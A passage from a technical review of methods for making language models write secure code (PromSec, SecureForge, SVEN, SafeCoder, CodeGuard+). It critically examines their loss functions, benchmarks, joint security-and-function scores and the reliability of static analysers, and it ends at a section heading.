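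These models are old, and most of the current agents that Wu and colleagues tested did benefit from a request for secure code, but such a request can have side effects. In *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces*, Urmi, Pourleyli and colleagues (2026) gave 424 security-sensitive Python tasks to GPT-4o and to LLaMA 3.1-8B, a small open model, using five prompts. Stronger security wording did not consistently reduce the number of programs with weaknesses. For GPT-4o, high-severity findings fell from 20.8% to 13.6%, while low-severity findings rose from 32% to 43.5%. The stricter prompts also led the models to remove or rewrite unsafe operations that the task had explicitly asked for, which satisfies a scanner but may not give the user the program they wanted.

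### How PromSec rewrites a prompt

A fixed prompt can't respond to the code that the model actually writes. Nazzal and Khreishah (2024), in *PromSec*, put the model in a loop that can:

1. The language model writes a program from the user's prompt.
2. A static analyser counts the weaknesses in the program. If it finds none, the loop ends.
3. Software converts the program into a graph.
4. A trained neural network changes the graph, aiming to remove weaknesses while keeping the program's function.
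5. Software turns the new graph back into code.
6. The language model reads this code and writes a detailed prompt that could have produced it.
7. The new prompt replaces the old one, and the loop returns to step 1.

The loop also ends after a fixed number of rounds. The analyser is Bandit for Python and SpotBugs for Java.

Suppose the user's prompt asks only for a function that looks up a user by email address, and the model builds the query by joining strings. If the network changes the graph so that the rebuilt code uses a parameterised query, the model might describe that code as "a function that looks up a user by email with a parameterised query". This description becomes the new prompt, so the next program is likely to use a parameterised query too. Because the new prompt describes the fix, PromSec needs no access to the model's internals.

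Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) point out in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* that the language model never receives the analyser's report. Bandit provides the number of weaknesses and the signal to stop, so the network has to produce the repair.

Nazzal and Khreishah tried three kinds of graph. An abstract syntax tree shows how the parts of a program nest, a control flow graph shows the order in which blocks of code can run, and a data flow graph shows how values move between operations. Control flow graphs gave the best results and data flow graphs the worst. A control flow graph is harder to turn back into code than a syntax tree, so the software compares the old and new graphs and edits the original program where they differ.

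The goal of the search is the prompt $p^*$ that minimises a weighted sum:

$$p^* = \arg\min_p \big[\alpha\,k(c) + \beta\,d(c, c_0)\big]$$

Here $c$ is the program that the model writes from prompt $p$, $k(c)$ is the number of weaknesses in $c$, and $d(c, c_0)$ measures how much its functionality differs from that of the original program $c_0$. Nazzal and Khreishah set both weights, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, to 1. If the original program has three weaknesses, the unchanged program scores 3, while a repaired version with no weaknesses and a distance of 0.4 scores 0.4.

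An empty program has no weaknesses, so the objective includes a distance term to penalise such solutions. How well this works depends on the term's scale. If distances never exceed 1, an empty program scores at most 1 and beats a faithful program with two weaknesses. The objective also treats the original program as the standard for correct behaviour, so it favours keeping any functional mistake in the first draft.

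### What does the repair network learn from?

Step 4 uses a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator produces altered program graphs, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones.

Nazzal and Khreishah argue that training a repair network on vulnerable programs paired with correct repairs, though the obvious method, doesn't suit the task because a program has many correct repairs. They collected three secure versions of each of 100 vulnerable Python programs and compared the programs' graphs. The secure versions differed from each other about as much as they differed from the vulnerable original, and often more.

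This is a fair argument against training on a single answer, but it also weakens Nazzal and Khreishah's measure of function. They mostly judge whether a program has kept its function by how similar its graph is to the original's. If programs with the same function can have very different graphs, low similarity doesn't mean the function has changed. They acknowledge that graph similarity is a proxy and that running the programs is more accurate.

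Instead of fixed answers, they train the generator with a contrastive loss, which compares each altered graph with the other graphs in the training set. The full loss for the generator is

$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

The adversarial part, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$, falls when the generator fools the discriminator, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The contrastive part first combines security and similarity into one number for the altered graph, $z_i = \alpha\,\Delta k_i + \beta\,S_i$, and then compares it with the corresponding numbers $z_{ij}$ for the other graphs:

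$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} = -\log \frac{e^{-z_i}}{e^{-z_i} + \sum_{j \neq i} e^{-z_{ij}}}$$

$\Delta k_i$ is the number of weaknesses before the change minus the number after it, so it is positive when the generator removes weaknesses. $S_i$ is the similarity between the original graph and the altered one. Each $z_{ij}$ is the same similarity measure applied to the original graph and another training graph.

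As printed, this loss rewards the opposite of what Nazzal and Khreishah want. Training lowers the loss by increasing the fraction, which grows as $z_i$ shrinks. The generator minimises $z_i$ by adding weaknesses and making the graph less similar to the original. Suppose both weights are 1, the similarity is 0.5 and the sum over the other graphs is 1. Removing two weaknesses then gives a loss of 2.58, leaving their number unchanged gives 0.97, and adding two gives 0.20.

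The most likely explanation is an error in the notation. Removing the minus signs from the exponents would make the loss reward fewer weaknesses and greater similarity. But elsewhere in the paper, Nazzal and Khreishah describe the graph term, $S_i$, as a distance. If it is, only the weakness term has the wrong sign.

Nazzal and Khreishah call the loss differentiable and update the generator by gradient descent, but they don't explain how they get a gradient from Bandit's count of weaknesses. Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights according to how the loss responds to a tiny change in them. Bandit reports a whole number after software has rebuilt the code, so a tiny change in the weights either leaves the count the same or makes it jump.

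If the training code treats the count as a fixed number, gradients can reach the generator only through the similarity term and the discriminator. The count would then affect how heavily training weights similarity, but it couldn't indicate which change to a graph removes a weakness. The discriminator wouldn't help either, because its real examples are the same training graphs that the generator is supposed to repair, so it rewards the generator for producing graphs that look unrepaired.

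Training another network to predict the count could get around this problem, as could reinforcement learning, which needs only a score. The paper doesn't describe either. PromSec's public release doesn't include a trained generator, so others can't inspect the network behind the published results. Lunghi and colleagues had to train their own with the published procedure, and the resulting system often broke programs.

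Nazzal and Khreishah have evidence that their network contributes to PromSec's results. When they ran the loop without it, PromSec removed far fewer weaknesses, so repeatedly rewriting prompts can't account for the whole effect. When they ran the network without the language model, the number of weaknesses fell about as much as with the full system, but the code became less similar to the original. They conclude that the network removes flaws and the language model preserves function. But the same pattern could arise if the network mostly deleted or scrambled risky code and the language model then restored a working program.

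### How well PromSec did in its own tests

For the main experiment, Nazzal and Khreishah trained the network on 500 graphs and tested PromSec on 100 Python programs, with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the language model and a limit of 20 rounds. The programs came from a collection of examples written to show particular weaknesses. The test started from existing code, so the language model had to infer the initial prompt. The experiment was therefore closer to repairing vulnerable programs than to answering a programmer's request.

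After one round, 68% of the programs still had at least one weakness, and after two rounds about 51% did. Nazzal and Khreishah write in the body of the paper that PromSec resolved "the majority of" the weaknesses within 20 rounds, but they don't give a percentage. In the abstract, they write that an earlier approach leaves some vulnerabilities in place, whereas PromSec "effectively resolves each of them". The Python results support the weaker claim, that PromSec resolves the majority. In a separate test on 100 Java prompts, they report that PromSec removed the weaknesses "perfectly".

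In every case, "resolved" means that the analyser no longer reports a weakness. PromSec also uses this analyser to decide when to stop. Lunghi and colleagues show that scoring code with the same analyser that guided it overstates the security gain.

Nazzal and Khreishah compared PromSec with two baselines. One tries seven prompts that give the model different amounts of information from Bandit's report, such as the line numbers or types of the weaknesses. The other repeats this over multiple rounds, each starting from the version with the fewest weaknesses so far. The prompt with no information from the report was the best choice for about a third of the programs, so more information didn't reliably help the model. PromSec left fewer weaknesses than the single round of seven prompts. Repeating the prompts removed more weaknesses than one round did, but changed the programs more.

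Fuzzing directly tested whether the new programs behaved like the originals, by running both on the same random inputs and comparing the outputs. The test covered 20 programs designed for the purpose, with 1,000 trials each. The original programs were open to SQL injection, command injection or both, and all three methods removed these weaknesses according to the analyser. All 20 programs still behaved like the originals with PromSec, compared with 11 after one round of the seven prompts and only 5 after repeated rounds.

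This test is better evidence than graph similarity, but 20 purpose-built programs are a small sample. Random inputs are also unlikely to contain an attack, so the test checks ordinary behaviour and doesn't independently confirm that the weaknesses are gone.

Round for round, PromSec was cheaper to run than the seven prompts. With up to 20 rounds, it needed about twice as many queries and twice as much time as a single round of the seven prompts, but far less than repeating them. These are averages per program:

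| | Seven prompts, one round | PromSec, one round | Seven prompts, repeated | PromSec, up to 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to the model | 7 | 2 | 127.5 | 14.4 |
| Input tokens | 1,153 | 359 | 22,756 | 2,360 |
| Output tokens | 575 | 256 | 10,348 | 1,904 |
| Analyser runs | 7 | 1 | 127.5 | 6.9 |
| Total time (seconds) | 35.6 | 10.0 | 649 | 70.9 |

Nazzal and Khreishah claim in their abstract savings of "more than an order-of-magnitude" in time, queries and analysis. PromSec used about a ninth of the queries and time that the repeated prompts did, so the claim holds only for the analysis. The baselines use so many queries and so much time partly because they try all seven prompts every time. A programmer who picked one prompt would need one query per round, fewer than PromSec's two. The table also excludes the resources used to train the network.

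PromSec's 14.4 queries per program would amount to about seven rounds at two queries per round, but Nazzal and Khreishah give an average of three rounds elsewhere. They also report that the optimised prompts work with other language models and that the network can handle weaknesses missing from its training data.

### Finding prompts that lead to insecure code

PromSec has to search again for every program. SecureForge, which Einstein and colleagues published in May 2026, searches once for a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every user's request. It needs only a model that developers can query and a static analyser, not a trained repair network. The analyser, Semgrep, matches code against a library of written patterns.

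SecureForge first looks for harmless requests that lead the target model to write vulnerable code. For each of the 25 software weaknesses that MITRE ranks as most dangerous, a language model turns examples from MITRE's catalogue into realistic coding tasks. It then removes any mention of attacks or vulnerabilities and adds ordinary requests for production-quality code. SecureForge keeps the tasks for which Semgrep flags the target model's answer. Removing the mentions of vulnerabilities made insecure answers more likely, so the models seem to write safer code when a prompt hints at a security risk.

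This gives 20 tasks per weakness. SecureForge uses ten for optimisation and sets the other ten aside for evaluation. To get more variety from the 250 optimisation tasks, it explores related prompts with a Markov chain, a random walk in which each step depends only on the current position:

1. A language model rewrites the current task as a different one that uses the same libraries and techniques.
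2. The target model attempts the new task several times, and SecureForge estimates how often its code contains a weakness.
3. If the new task leads to weaknesses at least as often as the current one, it becomes the current task. If not, it does so with a probability equal to the ratio of the two rates.

For example, a task that leads to weaknesses 20% of the time would have a 50% chance of replacing one that does so 40% of the time. The walk therefore favours prompts that often lead to weaknesses but can still move away from them to find others. It was up to twice as successful at finding new problem prompts as repeatedly rephrasing the original task. SecureForge takes 32 steps from each starting task and produces 80,000 prompts in total, which is consistent with 250 tasks, each with 32 steps for each of the ten models in the study.

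The calculation assumes that users are equally likely to type any fluent prompt, and that the rewriting model is as likely to change one task into another as to change it back. Neither assumption can be quite true, so the collection doesn't show how often real users run into each problem.

### Learning from written feedback

To turn these prompts into better instructions, SecureForge uses GEPA, a general prompt optimiser that Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, developed for all kinds of tasks. GEPA has a language model read what went wrong and rewrite the instructions. It starts with one simple prompt and repeats these steps:

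1. Choose a prompt from the pool of candidates.
2. Run the target model with it on a few tasks, and collect the outputs, the scores and any written feedback, such as error messages.
3. Give all this to a language model, which works out what the prompt lacks and writes a new version.
4. Test the new version on the same tasks. If it scores higher, add it to the pool and score it on a larger validation set.

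When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the validation set.

Always improving the prompt with the best average score can leave the search stuck with one approach. GEPA therefore keeps any prompt that does best on at least one validation task, unless another prompt makes it redundant. It then picks one of these prompts at random to improve, favouring those that lead on more tasks. Suppose prompt A leads on two tasks about database queries, and prompt B leads on one about file paths. GEPA would work on A two-thirds of the time and on B one-third, so it could still build on what B does well. In a test on four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always choosing the prompt with the best average.

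Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with MIPROv2, an earlier optimiser that searches for instructions and worked examples together. On six benchmarks, including mathematics and question answering, MIPROv2 raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0 to 58.7, and GEPA raised it to 65.2. On Qwen3 8B, GEPA gained 9.6 points using about 3,900 runs of the model per benchmark on average, while reinforcement learning gained 3.7 points using 24,000. None of the six benchmarks tests code security.

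SecureForge avoids PromSec's gradient problem by using written feedback. It scores each program +1 if Semgrep finds no weaknesses and −1 if it finds any, and reports the type of each weakness and the lines where it occurs. GPT-5.4 uses these findings to revise the system prompt. This doesn't require a formula connecting Semgrep's findings to the prompt's wording, because GPT-5.4 can interpret a report of, for example, SQL injection on line 12.

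The score doesn't include functional tests, so a system prompt could in principle do well by making the model write less. Einstein and colleagues checked for this afterwards with unit tests.

### What SecureForge achieved

The researchers tested ten models: GPT-5.4 in three sizes, GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2, three Qwen models and CodeLlama 7B. Each model attempted the 250 evaluation tasks ten times. A language model wrote the unit tests, and the researchers checked 50 of them by hand.

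Einstein and colleagues compared the optimised system prompt with three fixed prompts. One only asks for code. Another, labelled "Secure", reminds the model that it is writing production code and should, for example, disable debugging output, but the printed prompt doesn't contain the word "secure". The strongest adds that static analysis will check the code for CWEs and that the code must be secure. The researchers say it also gives information about the weakness under test.

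Even with the strongest prompt, more than 13% of the test-passing programs from frontier models contained a weakness that Semgrep could detect. Einstein and colleagues also report that 12.7% of all programs both passed the tests and were vulnerable. Such programs are especially risky because a developer who relies on unit tests has no reason to look at them again. SecureForge had selected tasks that led models to write vulnerable code, so these rates don't describe everyday coding.

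The optimised prompts reduced the rate of vulnerable programs by up to 48%, the best result among the ten models, while the share of programs that passed the tests stayed about the same. A reduction of that size would take a model from weaknesses in 23% of its programs to about 12%.

Part of that reduction may come from how SecureForge chose its tasks. According to the caption of the main chart, the "before" rates come from the stage that searches for problem prompts, and the "after" rates come from new tasks. If the tasks differ, the "before" rates could be too high, because some tasks may have been included after the model happened to write insecure code. The comparison with the fixed prompts on the GPT models is more convincing because every prompt was tested on the same tasks, and the optimised prompt still did best. It also beat a prompt from MIPRO by a statistically significant margin.

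The improvement covered every type of weakness except code injection, in which a program runs an attacker's text as code, and missing authentication. Einstein and colleagues suspect that authentication requires design decisions that a single file can't capture. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that agents did worst when security depended on a policy that the task didn't specify. The optimised prompts left the ratio of severe to medium findings roughly unchanged, whereas the fixed prompts in Urmi and colleagues' study replaced severe weaknesses with milder ones.

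As with PromSec, a single analyser both guides the search and measures the result. Einstein and colleagues evaluated the prompt on new tasks, which guards against a prompt that works only on the tasks used to optimise it. But a prompt could still score well by leading the model to avoid the patterns Semgrep detects while leaving other flaws in place.

They also tested the prompts on 203 Python tasks adapted from developers' real sessions with coding agents. The share of programs that passed the tests and had no detected weakness rose by up to 13.5% on these tasks. All the experiments involved writing new Python code in a single reply, so they don't cover an agent that edits a project over many steps.

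A developer could instead scan each program and ask the model to try again whenever Semgrep finds a weakness. Einstein and colleagues tried this with the GPT models, telling the model which line was at fault. With the optimised prompt, a few retries left fewer tasks with detected weaknesses than 30 retries with any of the fixed prompts. So optimising the prompt first could save many queries, even for a developer who already scans generated code.

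Einstein and colleagues put the one-time cost of finding a system prompt at about $150 per model, but the figures they give, 50 million tokens at $15 per million, come to $750. Either amount is small for a company that uses the prompt across thousands of requests. The company may have to repeat the search for each new model, though, because a prompt that makes one model's code more secure may not work for another.

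## Do the gains hold when the same code must be both secure and working?

The evaluations of SVEN and SafeCoder both measured security on one set of programs and correctness on another. A model can do well on both and still write useless code whenever a task is risky, because a function that does nothing contains no vulnerability. Dai, Xu and Tao (2026) give an example in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, the conference version of their comparison of four methods. They asked DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, an open model, for a function that creates a folder and fills it with small text files. The program passed every test but used the folder name it received without checking it, which is a path traversal flaw. When they applied the hardening method CodeGuard+, the model wrote only the imports and the function's declaration. Scanners find no flaw in that code, so it raises the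 security rate.

The original scores can't be compared with each other either. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a short paper on weaknesses in this research, point out that every method came with its own tests:

| Method | Security test | Analyser | Test of function |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 18 scenarios | CodeQL | HumanEval |
| SafeCoder | 60 scenarios | CodeQL | HumanEval, MBPP |
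| PromSec | Its own Python and Java programs | Bandit, SpotBugs | Graph similarity, fuzzing of 20 programs |
| CodeGuard+ | 91 prompts | CodeQL and Sonar | Unit tests on the same 91 prompts |

Only CodeGuard+ tested whether the same programs were both secure and working. If SVEN and PromSec each had a security rate of 80%, the two figures would cover different tasks and flaws, and would come from scanners of different strictness. The position paper lists 60 scenarios for SVEN, but that is SafeCoder's number.

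### One score for both properties

CodeGuard+ comes from Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*. They had noticed that SVEN sometimes answered a prompt with nothing but comments, which counted as secure. They therefore adapted pass@k so that a program has to pass the unit tests and the security check together. If $s$ of the $n$ programs for a task do both, then

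$$\text{secure-pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-s}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over all tasks. For a single attempt, this is just $s/n$. Suppose a model writes ten programs, of which six pass the tests and seven show no vulnerability. Anywhere from three to six of them could do both, so Secure-Pass@1 lies between 0.3 and 0.6, and the two separate scores can't narrow it down.

The joint score also counts every program, whereas SVEN's security rate counts identical programs only once. If a model writes the same vulnerable program nine times and a secure one once, SVEN's security rate is 50%, although a programmer would get the vulnerable program nine times out of ten.

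Dai and colleagues consider Secure-Pass@1 too strict, because a program that fails one test out of six may need only a small repair. Their alternative, SAFE, gives partial credit for function but none for vulnerable code:

$$\text{SAFE@}k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{secure}_i \cdot \frac{e^{\,p_i} - 1}{e - 1}$$

Here $\text{secure}_i$ is 1 if the analysers find nothing in program $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $p_i$ is the share of unit tests it passes. A secure program that passes half its tests scores $(e^{0.5} - 1)/(e - 1)$, or 0.38. One that passes nine tests out of ten scores 0.85, and one that passes two out of ten scores 0.13. The exponential keeps scores low for programs that fail most of their tests, but an almost empty function can still score slightly above zero if its output happens to pass some of them.

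### SVEN's joint score

To apply their score, Fu and colleagues needed security scenarios with unit tests. They took 91 prompts in C, C++ and Python, covering 34 weaknesses, from two earlier collections, including the Copilot study's. They then rewrote the prompts so that the generated code could be tested. One original prompt asked the model to "unsubscribe" an email address, which could mean several things. The new version asks it to delete the address from the database, and uses a database library that runs from a local file.

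They then compared CodeGen-2.7B with and without SVEN's published prefix, sampling ten programs per prompt in each of ten runs. A program counted as secure if neither CodeQL nor Sonar flagged it. The column for working but vulnerable programs is the difference between the two columns before it:

| Model and sampling | Works | Works and secure | Works but vulnerable | Security rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
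| CodeGen, ordinary sampling | 49.9 | 26.1 | 23.8 | 53.7 |
| SVEN, ordinary sampling | 43.0 | 29.1 | 13.8 | 71.9 |
| CodeGen, beam sampling | 61.4 | 33.8 | 27.6 | 54.1 |
| SVEN, beam sampling | 55.2 | 36.3 | 18.9 | 67.4 |
| CodeGen, beam sampling with constraints | 61.1 | 51.3 | 9.8 | 79.1 |

With ordinary sampling, SVEN raised the security rate by 18 points but the joint score for secure and working code by only 3. Fu and colleagues conclude that SVEN improves security by sacrificing correctness and may be weaker than people had believed.

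The same figures can also be read more favourably. SVEN cut the number of working but vulnerable programs by about 40%, from 23.8 to 13.8 per 100. Of that drop of 10, about 7 is matched by a fall in the total number of working programs and 3 by a rise in the number that are both working and secure. The joint score treats broken code and vulnerable code as equally bad, although *CWEVAL* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers easily spot and discard incorrect code but often overlook a vulnerability in code that works. For someone who runs the tests anyway, replacing a hidden flaw with a visible failure is an improvement, though an inconvenient one.

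In some tasks, however, SVEN gained security only by breaking the program. On 11 of the 33 prompts for the nine weaknesses SVEN was trained on, its joint score was lower than CodeGen's even though its security rate was at least as high. One of these prompts asks for a web page that greets a visitor by name, a task on which He and Vechev had reported one of SVEN's largest gains. With SVEN, the security rate on this prompt rose from 22.8% to 100%, but the joint score fell from 18% to 4%. On the task of deleting an email address, the joint score fell by 74 points. SVEN correctly used the form of a parameterised query, passing the address separately from the command, but the command itself was often just `SELECT?`, which isn't a valid query.

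The sampling method mattered more than the prefix. Beam sampling, which develops several partial programs side by side and keeps the most promising ones, raised plain CodeGen's joint score by 7.7 points without any security training.

Adding constraints, a method that later papers call CodeGuard+, helped most. For each prompt, Fu and colleagues wrote down phrases that the program must or must not contain, such as `snprintf` instead of `sprintf`, or a template for a bounds check. During sampling, the software pushes some of the partial programs towards the required phrases and blocks the forbidden ones. This raised CodeGen's joint score to 51.3%, above the 47.5% of GPT-4, a far larger model. But GPT-4 was not given the constraints, which tell the model how to avoid the flaw that the prompt is designed to provoke. The result therefore shows how well a model does when someone who knows the flaw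 has told it how to avoid it. Fu and colleagues consider an undergraduate course in security enough preparation for writing the constraints.

### Four methods on two larger benchmarks

Dai and colleagues tested whether the main methods, SVEN, SafeCoder, CodeGuard+ and PromSec, produce code that is both secure and working. They used five open models with up to 16 billion parameters, and tested only PromSec on GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o. The tasks were mostly in Python and came from two sets, BigCodeBench and SecCodePLT, each with more than 1,000 tasks. BigCodeBench has general programming tasks with unit tests. SecCodePLT targets security but had no unit tests to check whether code worked, so they had a language model generate inputs and ran the reference solution to get the expected outputs. They counted a program as secure only if CodeQL, Bearer and Bandit all found no problems.

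Dai and colleagues tested 21 combinations of method and model on BigCodeBench. Their significance tests showed that Secure-Pass@1 fell in 13, rose in two and did not clearly change in six. PromSec did worst, cutting the score by more than half on Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder.

Both increases came from CodeGuard+, on CodeLlama and Mistral, with help from two extra steps. Dai and colleagues scanned the unhardened model's programs before choosing the constraints, so the constraints targeted flaws already found in its code. They also ran a script to correct the indentation of CodeGuard+'s output on only these two models, because most of the programs would not have run otherwise.

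On SecCodePLT, only two of the 21 changes were significant. Scores had little room to fall, since even unhardened GPT-4o reached a joint score of just 4%. The low scores may partly reflect how Dai and colleagues built the tests, because a program fails if it handles an unusual input sensibly but differently from the reference solution. These results are therefore much weaker evidence than those on BigCodeBench, whether they show gains or losses.

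The results for the commercial models on BigCodeBench show the same trade as SVEN's on CodeGen. The column for working programs with a detected vulnerability is again a difference:

| Model | Works | Works, nothing detected | Works, vulnerability detected | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 50.8 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 44.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo with PromSec | 31.7 | 24.5 | 7.2 | 38.1 |
| GPT-4o | 60.4 | 37.7 | 22.7 | 47.9 |
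| GPT-4o with PromSec | 46.2 | 35.6 | 10.6 | 47.7 |

PromSec cut the number of working programs with a detected flaw by more than half. It also lowered the number of good programs. The drop was clear for GPT-3.5-Turbo but could be due to chance for GPT-4o. Nazzal and Khreishah used GPT-3.5-Turbo for their main PromSec experiment, so the choice of model can't explain the clear drop.

Dai and colleagues state that GPT-3.5-Turbo's SAFE score dropped by 28%, but their own figures show a drop from 0.4445 to 0.3810, which is 14%. Secure-Pass@1 fell by 24%, so most of the programs that PromSec broke must have still partly worked.

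### What happened to the broken programs

To find out why programs stopped working, Dai and colleagues looked at DeepSeek-Coder's results on BigCodeBench one by one. Their percentages imply that the unhardened model solved 368 tasks, 146 of them with a detected vulnerability and 222 without. The table follows these programs after each method was applied:

| Method | Vulnerable programs that became clean but broken (of 146) | Cause: risky code removed | Clean programs that broke but stayed clean (of 222) |
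|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 69 | 52 (75%) | 132 |
| SafeCoder | 20 | 12 (60%) | 63 |
| CodeGuard+ | 31 | 21 (68%) | 88 |
| PromSec | 63 | 58 (92%) | 155 |

In most of the inspected cases, the method had removed the flaw by deleting the code around it. In a few others, the model wrote gibberish, such as "task" repeated many times, or solved a different problem. Five of SafeCoder's 20 cases were still insecure because the analysers had missed a flaw.

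The 92% for PromSec fits the suspicion that its repair network mostly deletes risky code. It contrasts with Nazzal and Khreishah's small fuzzing test, in which every program kept its behaviour.

Removing risky code can't be the whole explanation, because the methods also broke many programs in which the analysers had found nothing to remove. Some of this is ordinary turnover. CodeGuard+ broke 88 of the 222 good programs, but DeepSeek-Coder's joint score was practically the same with and without it, so the model must have gained about as many good programs on other tasks as it lost on these. The table exaggerates the harm because it lists only the losses. With SVEN and PromSec, the joint score fell because the gains on other tasks were smaller than the losses.

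Some secure programs also became vulnerable, on average 4% of them on BigCodeBench and 7% on SecCodePLT. In one task, Qwen2.5-Coder had to copy a spreadsheet into a new file. Without hardening, it used a data library to read and write the file. With CodeGuard+, it built an operating system command out of the two file names, which opens the program to command injection. In the worst case, PromSec with DeepSeek-Coder on SecCodePLT, 24% of the secure, working programs became vulnerable while still working, but that is only about 10 programs out of 41. Any change to a model or prompt produces different programs, so a few such reversals would be likely even if a method had no effect on security.

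### How much do the analysers miss?

All these joint scores depend on how the analysers classify the code. In Dai and colleagues' tests, CodeQL rated nearly 100% of the programs secure for every method and for the unhardened models, which left almost no room to measure improvement. Bandit and Bearer were stricter. For Qwen2.5-Coder with SafeCoder on BigCodeBench, CodeQL rated 98.8% of the programs secure, Bandit 74.8% and Bearer 65.4%.

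The analysers also gave conflicting results about which methods help. On SecCodePLT, PromSec made the code of DeepSeek-Coder and Mistral more secure according to Bandit and less secure according to Bearer. PromSec uses Bandit to decide when to stop, so this is what one would expect from a method that learns to pass Bandit's checks.

To see who was right, Dai and colleagues took a random sample of programs that Mistral had written with SVEN and examined them by hand. They mention 44 programs, but the results they list add up to 42, half of them vulnerable:

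| Judge | Vulnerable programs caught (of 21) | Clean programs wrongly flagged (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (language model) | 20 | 18 |
| Llama3.3-70B (language model) | 21 | 21 |

CodeQL missed 19 of the 21 vulnerable programs. Llama flagged every program, so its results can't separate vulnerable code from secure code, and Qwen flagged nearly every program. The sample covers one method, one model and one benchmark, so the exact rates could be quite different elsewhere. But CodeQL's score is far too low to be due to chance, and both SVEN and SafeCoder rely on CodeQL for their main security results.

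Even pooled, the three analysers caught at most 14 of the 21 vulnerable programs and wrongly flagged at least 6 of the 21 clean ones. In their position paper, Tessa and colleagues call SVEN's joint score of 29% an upper bound, because further analysers could only find more flaws. That holds for the measured score, but the true share of secure, working programs could be higher than 29% if some of the existing flags are false alarms.

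A flaw can escape an analyser because of a small difference in how the programmer writes it. Peng and colleagues show this with a web function that should redirect visitors only to addresses under `example.com`. A careless version checks whether the text `example.com` occurs in the address, so it also accepts `a.example.com.attack.com`. CodeQL's rule catches this when the text stands directly in the comparison. If the programmer first stores the same text in a variable, the rule no longer matches, and CodeQL reports nothing. (They also present a program that CodeQL supposedly flags without reason. But its check accepts `attack-example.com`, so CodeQL was right.)

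In another example in the position paper, from SVEN, a program loads a login token from a web request using pickle, a Python format that can run an attacker's code when the data is loaded. Bandit flagged the program, but CodeQL stopped tracking the data when it passed into an error-handling block and found no vulnerability.

Peng and colleagues' own benchmark, CWEval, runs the code instead of scanning it. It covers 31 weaknesses in five languages, and every task comes with a secure and an insecure solution. In the redirect task, a functional test checks that the program accepts `music.example.com`, and a security test checks that it rejects `attack-example.com`. The insecure solution must pass the functional tests and fail a security test, which shows that the tests can distinguish it from the secure one. For other weaknesses, the security tests measure running time, detect invalid memory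 access or check that a database is still intact. Writing these tests takes much more work per task than running a scanner, and they can only find attacks that their writer thought of.

SafeCoder's gains under CodeQL disappeared on CWEval when Li and colleagues compared it with Secure-Instruct.

### A comparison without a baseline

In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) tested SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec on CodeSecEval, a benchmark that then had 180 Python tasks. They reported joint scores for security and functionality between 7.0% and 15.5%. Most of their study concerns reworded prompts, but they also tested the methods on unaltered ones. According to *Toward Secure Code Generation* (2024), annotators revised the solutions to each task until the secure one passed every test and the insecure one failed at least one security test.

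Tessa and colleagues judged every program with CodeQL, Bandit, GPT-4o and the unit tests, which check function and security together. These are the percentages that each judge accepted, out of all the programs that the models should have written:

| Judge | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 66.3 | 64.8 | 98.5 |
| Bandit | 61.2 | 54.6 | 80.7 |
| GPT-4o | 7.0 | 10.1 | 20.6 |
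| Unit tests | 5.8 | 3.0 | 13.3 |
| "Consensus" of all four | 7.0 | 10.2 | 15.5 |
| Programs that didn't run | 46.0 | 37.0 | 60.0 |

The consensus row can't be right. A program must pass the unit tests to satisfy all four judges, so the consensus can't be higher than the unit test score, yet it is for all three methods. For SVEN and SafeCoder, it is almost identical to GPT-4o's score. The shares of programs labelled vulnerable are also nearly the same, at 72.4% for the consensus and 72.2% for GPT-4o with SVEN, and 63.3% for both with SafeCoder. The row most likely repeats GPT-4o's verdicts. If the unit test scores are correct, the true consensus is at most 5.8%, 3.0% and 13.3%, so the methods do even worse than the row shows.

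The headline finding is that static analysers "overestimate security by 7 to 21 times". That figure is CodeQL's score divided by the unit test score. But CodeQL doesn't measure whether a program works, so the ratio mixes the flaws CodeQL misses with the models' programming mistakes. For a model that rarely solves a task, the ratio would be very large even if CodeQL made no errors.

More importantly, Tessa and colleagues didn't run the joint test on the same models without hardening. Without that baseline, the test can't show that the methods "systematically compromise functionality", as they write. CodeGen might have solved 2% of these tasks without SVEN, or 10%. The scores can't be used to rank the methods either, because SVEN ran on CodeGen, SafeCoder on CodeLlama-7B and PromSec on GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much stronger model. PromSec also started from complete vulnerable programs, while the other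 two had to finish incomplete ones.

Even much stronger models that use none of these methods often score low when code must be both secure and working. On *SecureVibeBench* (2026), which has 105 tasks from real C and C++ projects, the best coding agent tested produced correct and secure solutions 23.8% of the time, about as often as the best agent on Wu and colleagues' tasks.

Some of the tests in CodeSecEval may also be impossible to pass. In one task, the prompt tells the model to decode a login token and load it with pickle, but the test supplies a token in JSON, which pickle can't read. The secure solution is to ignore the instruction and use JSON, but nothing in the prompt suggests this. SVEN's program followed the prompt and failed with an error saying that the token could not be decoded. The current version of *Toward Secure Code Generation* reports that CodeSecEval has since been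 enlarged to 255 tasks, leaving out five others for which several quite different solutions would have been secure.

Other failures do seem to come from the methods. One task asks for a function named `create_private_key`. PromSec's program generates a strong 2,048-bit key, but it is a script that doesn't define the function, so the test can't call it. PromSec can lose a detail such as a name each time it rewrites the prompt.

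### Were the retests fair to the methods?

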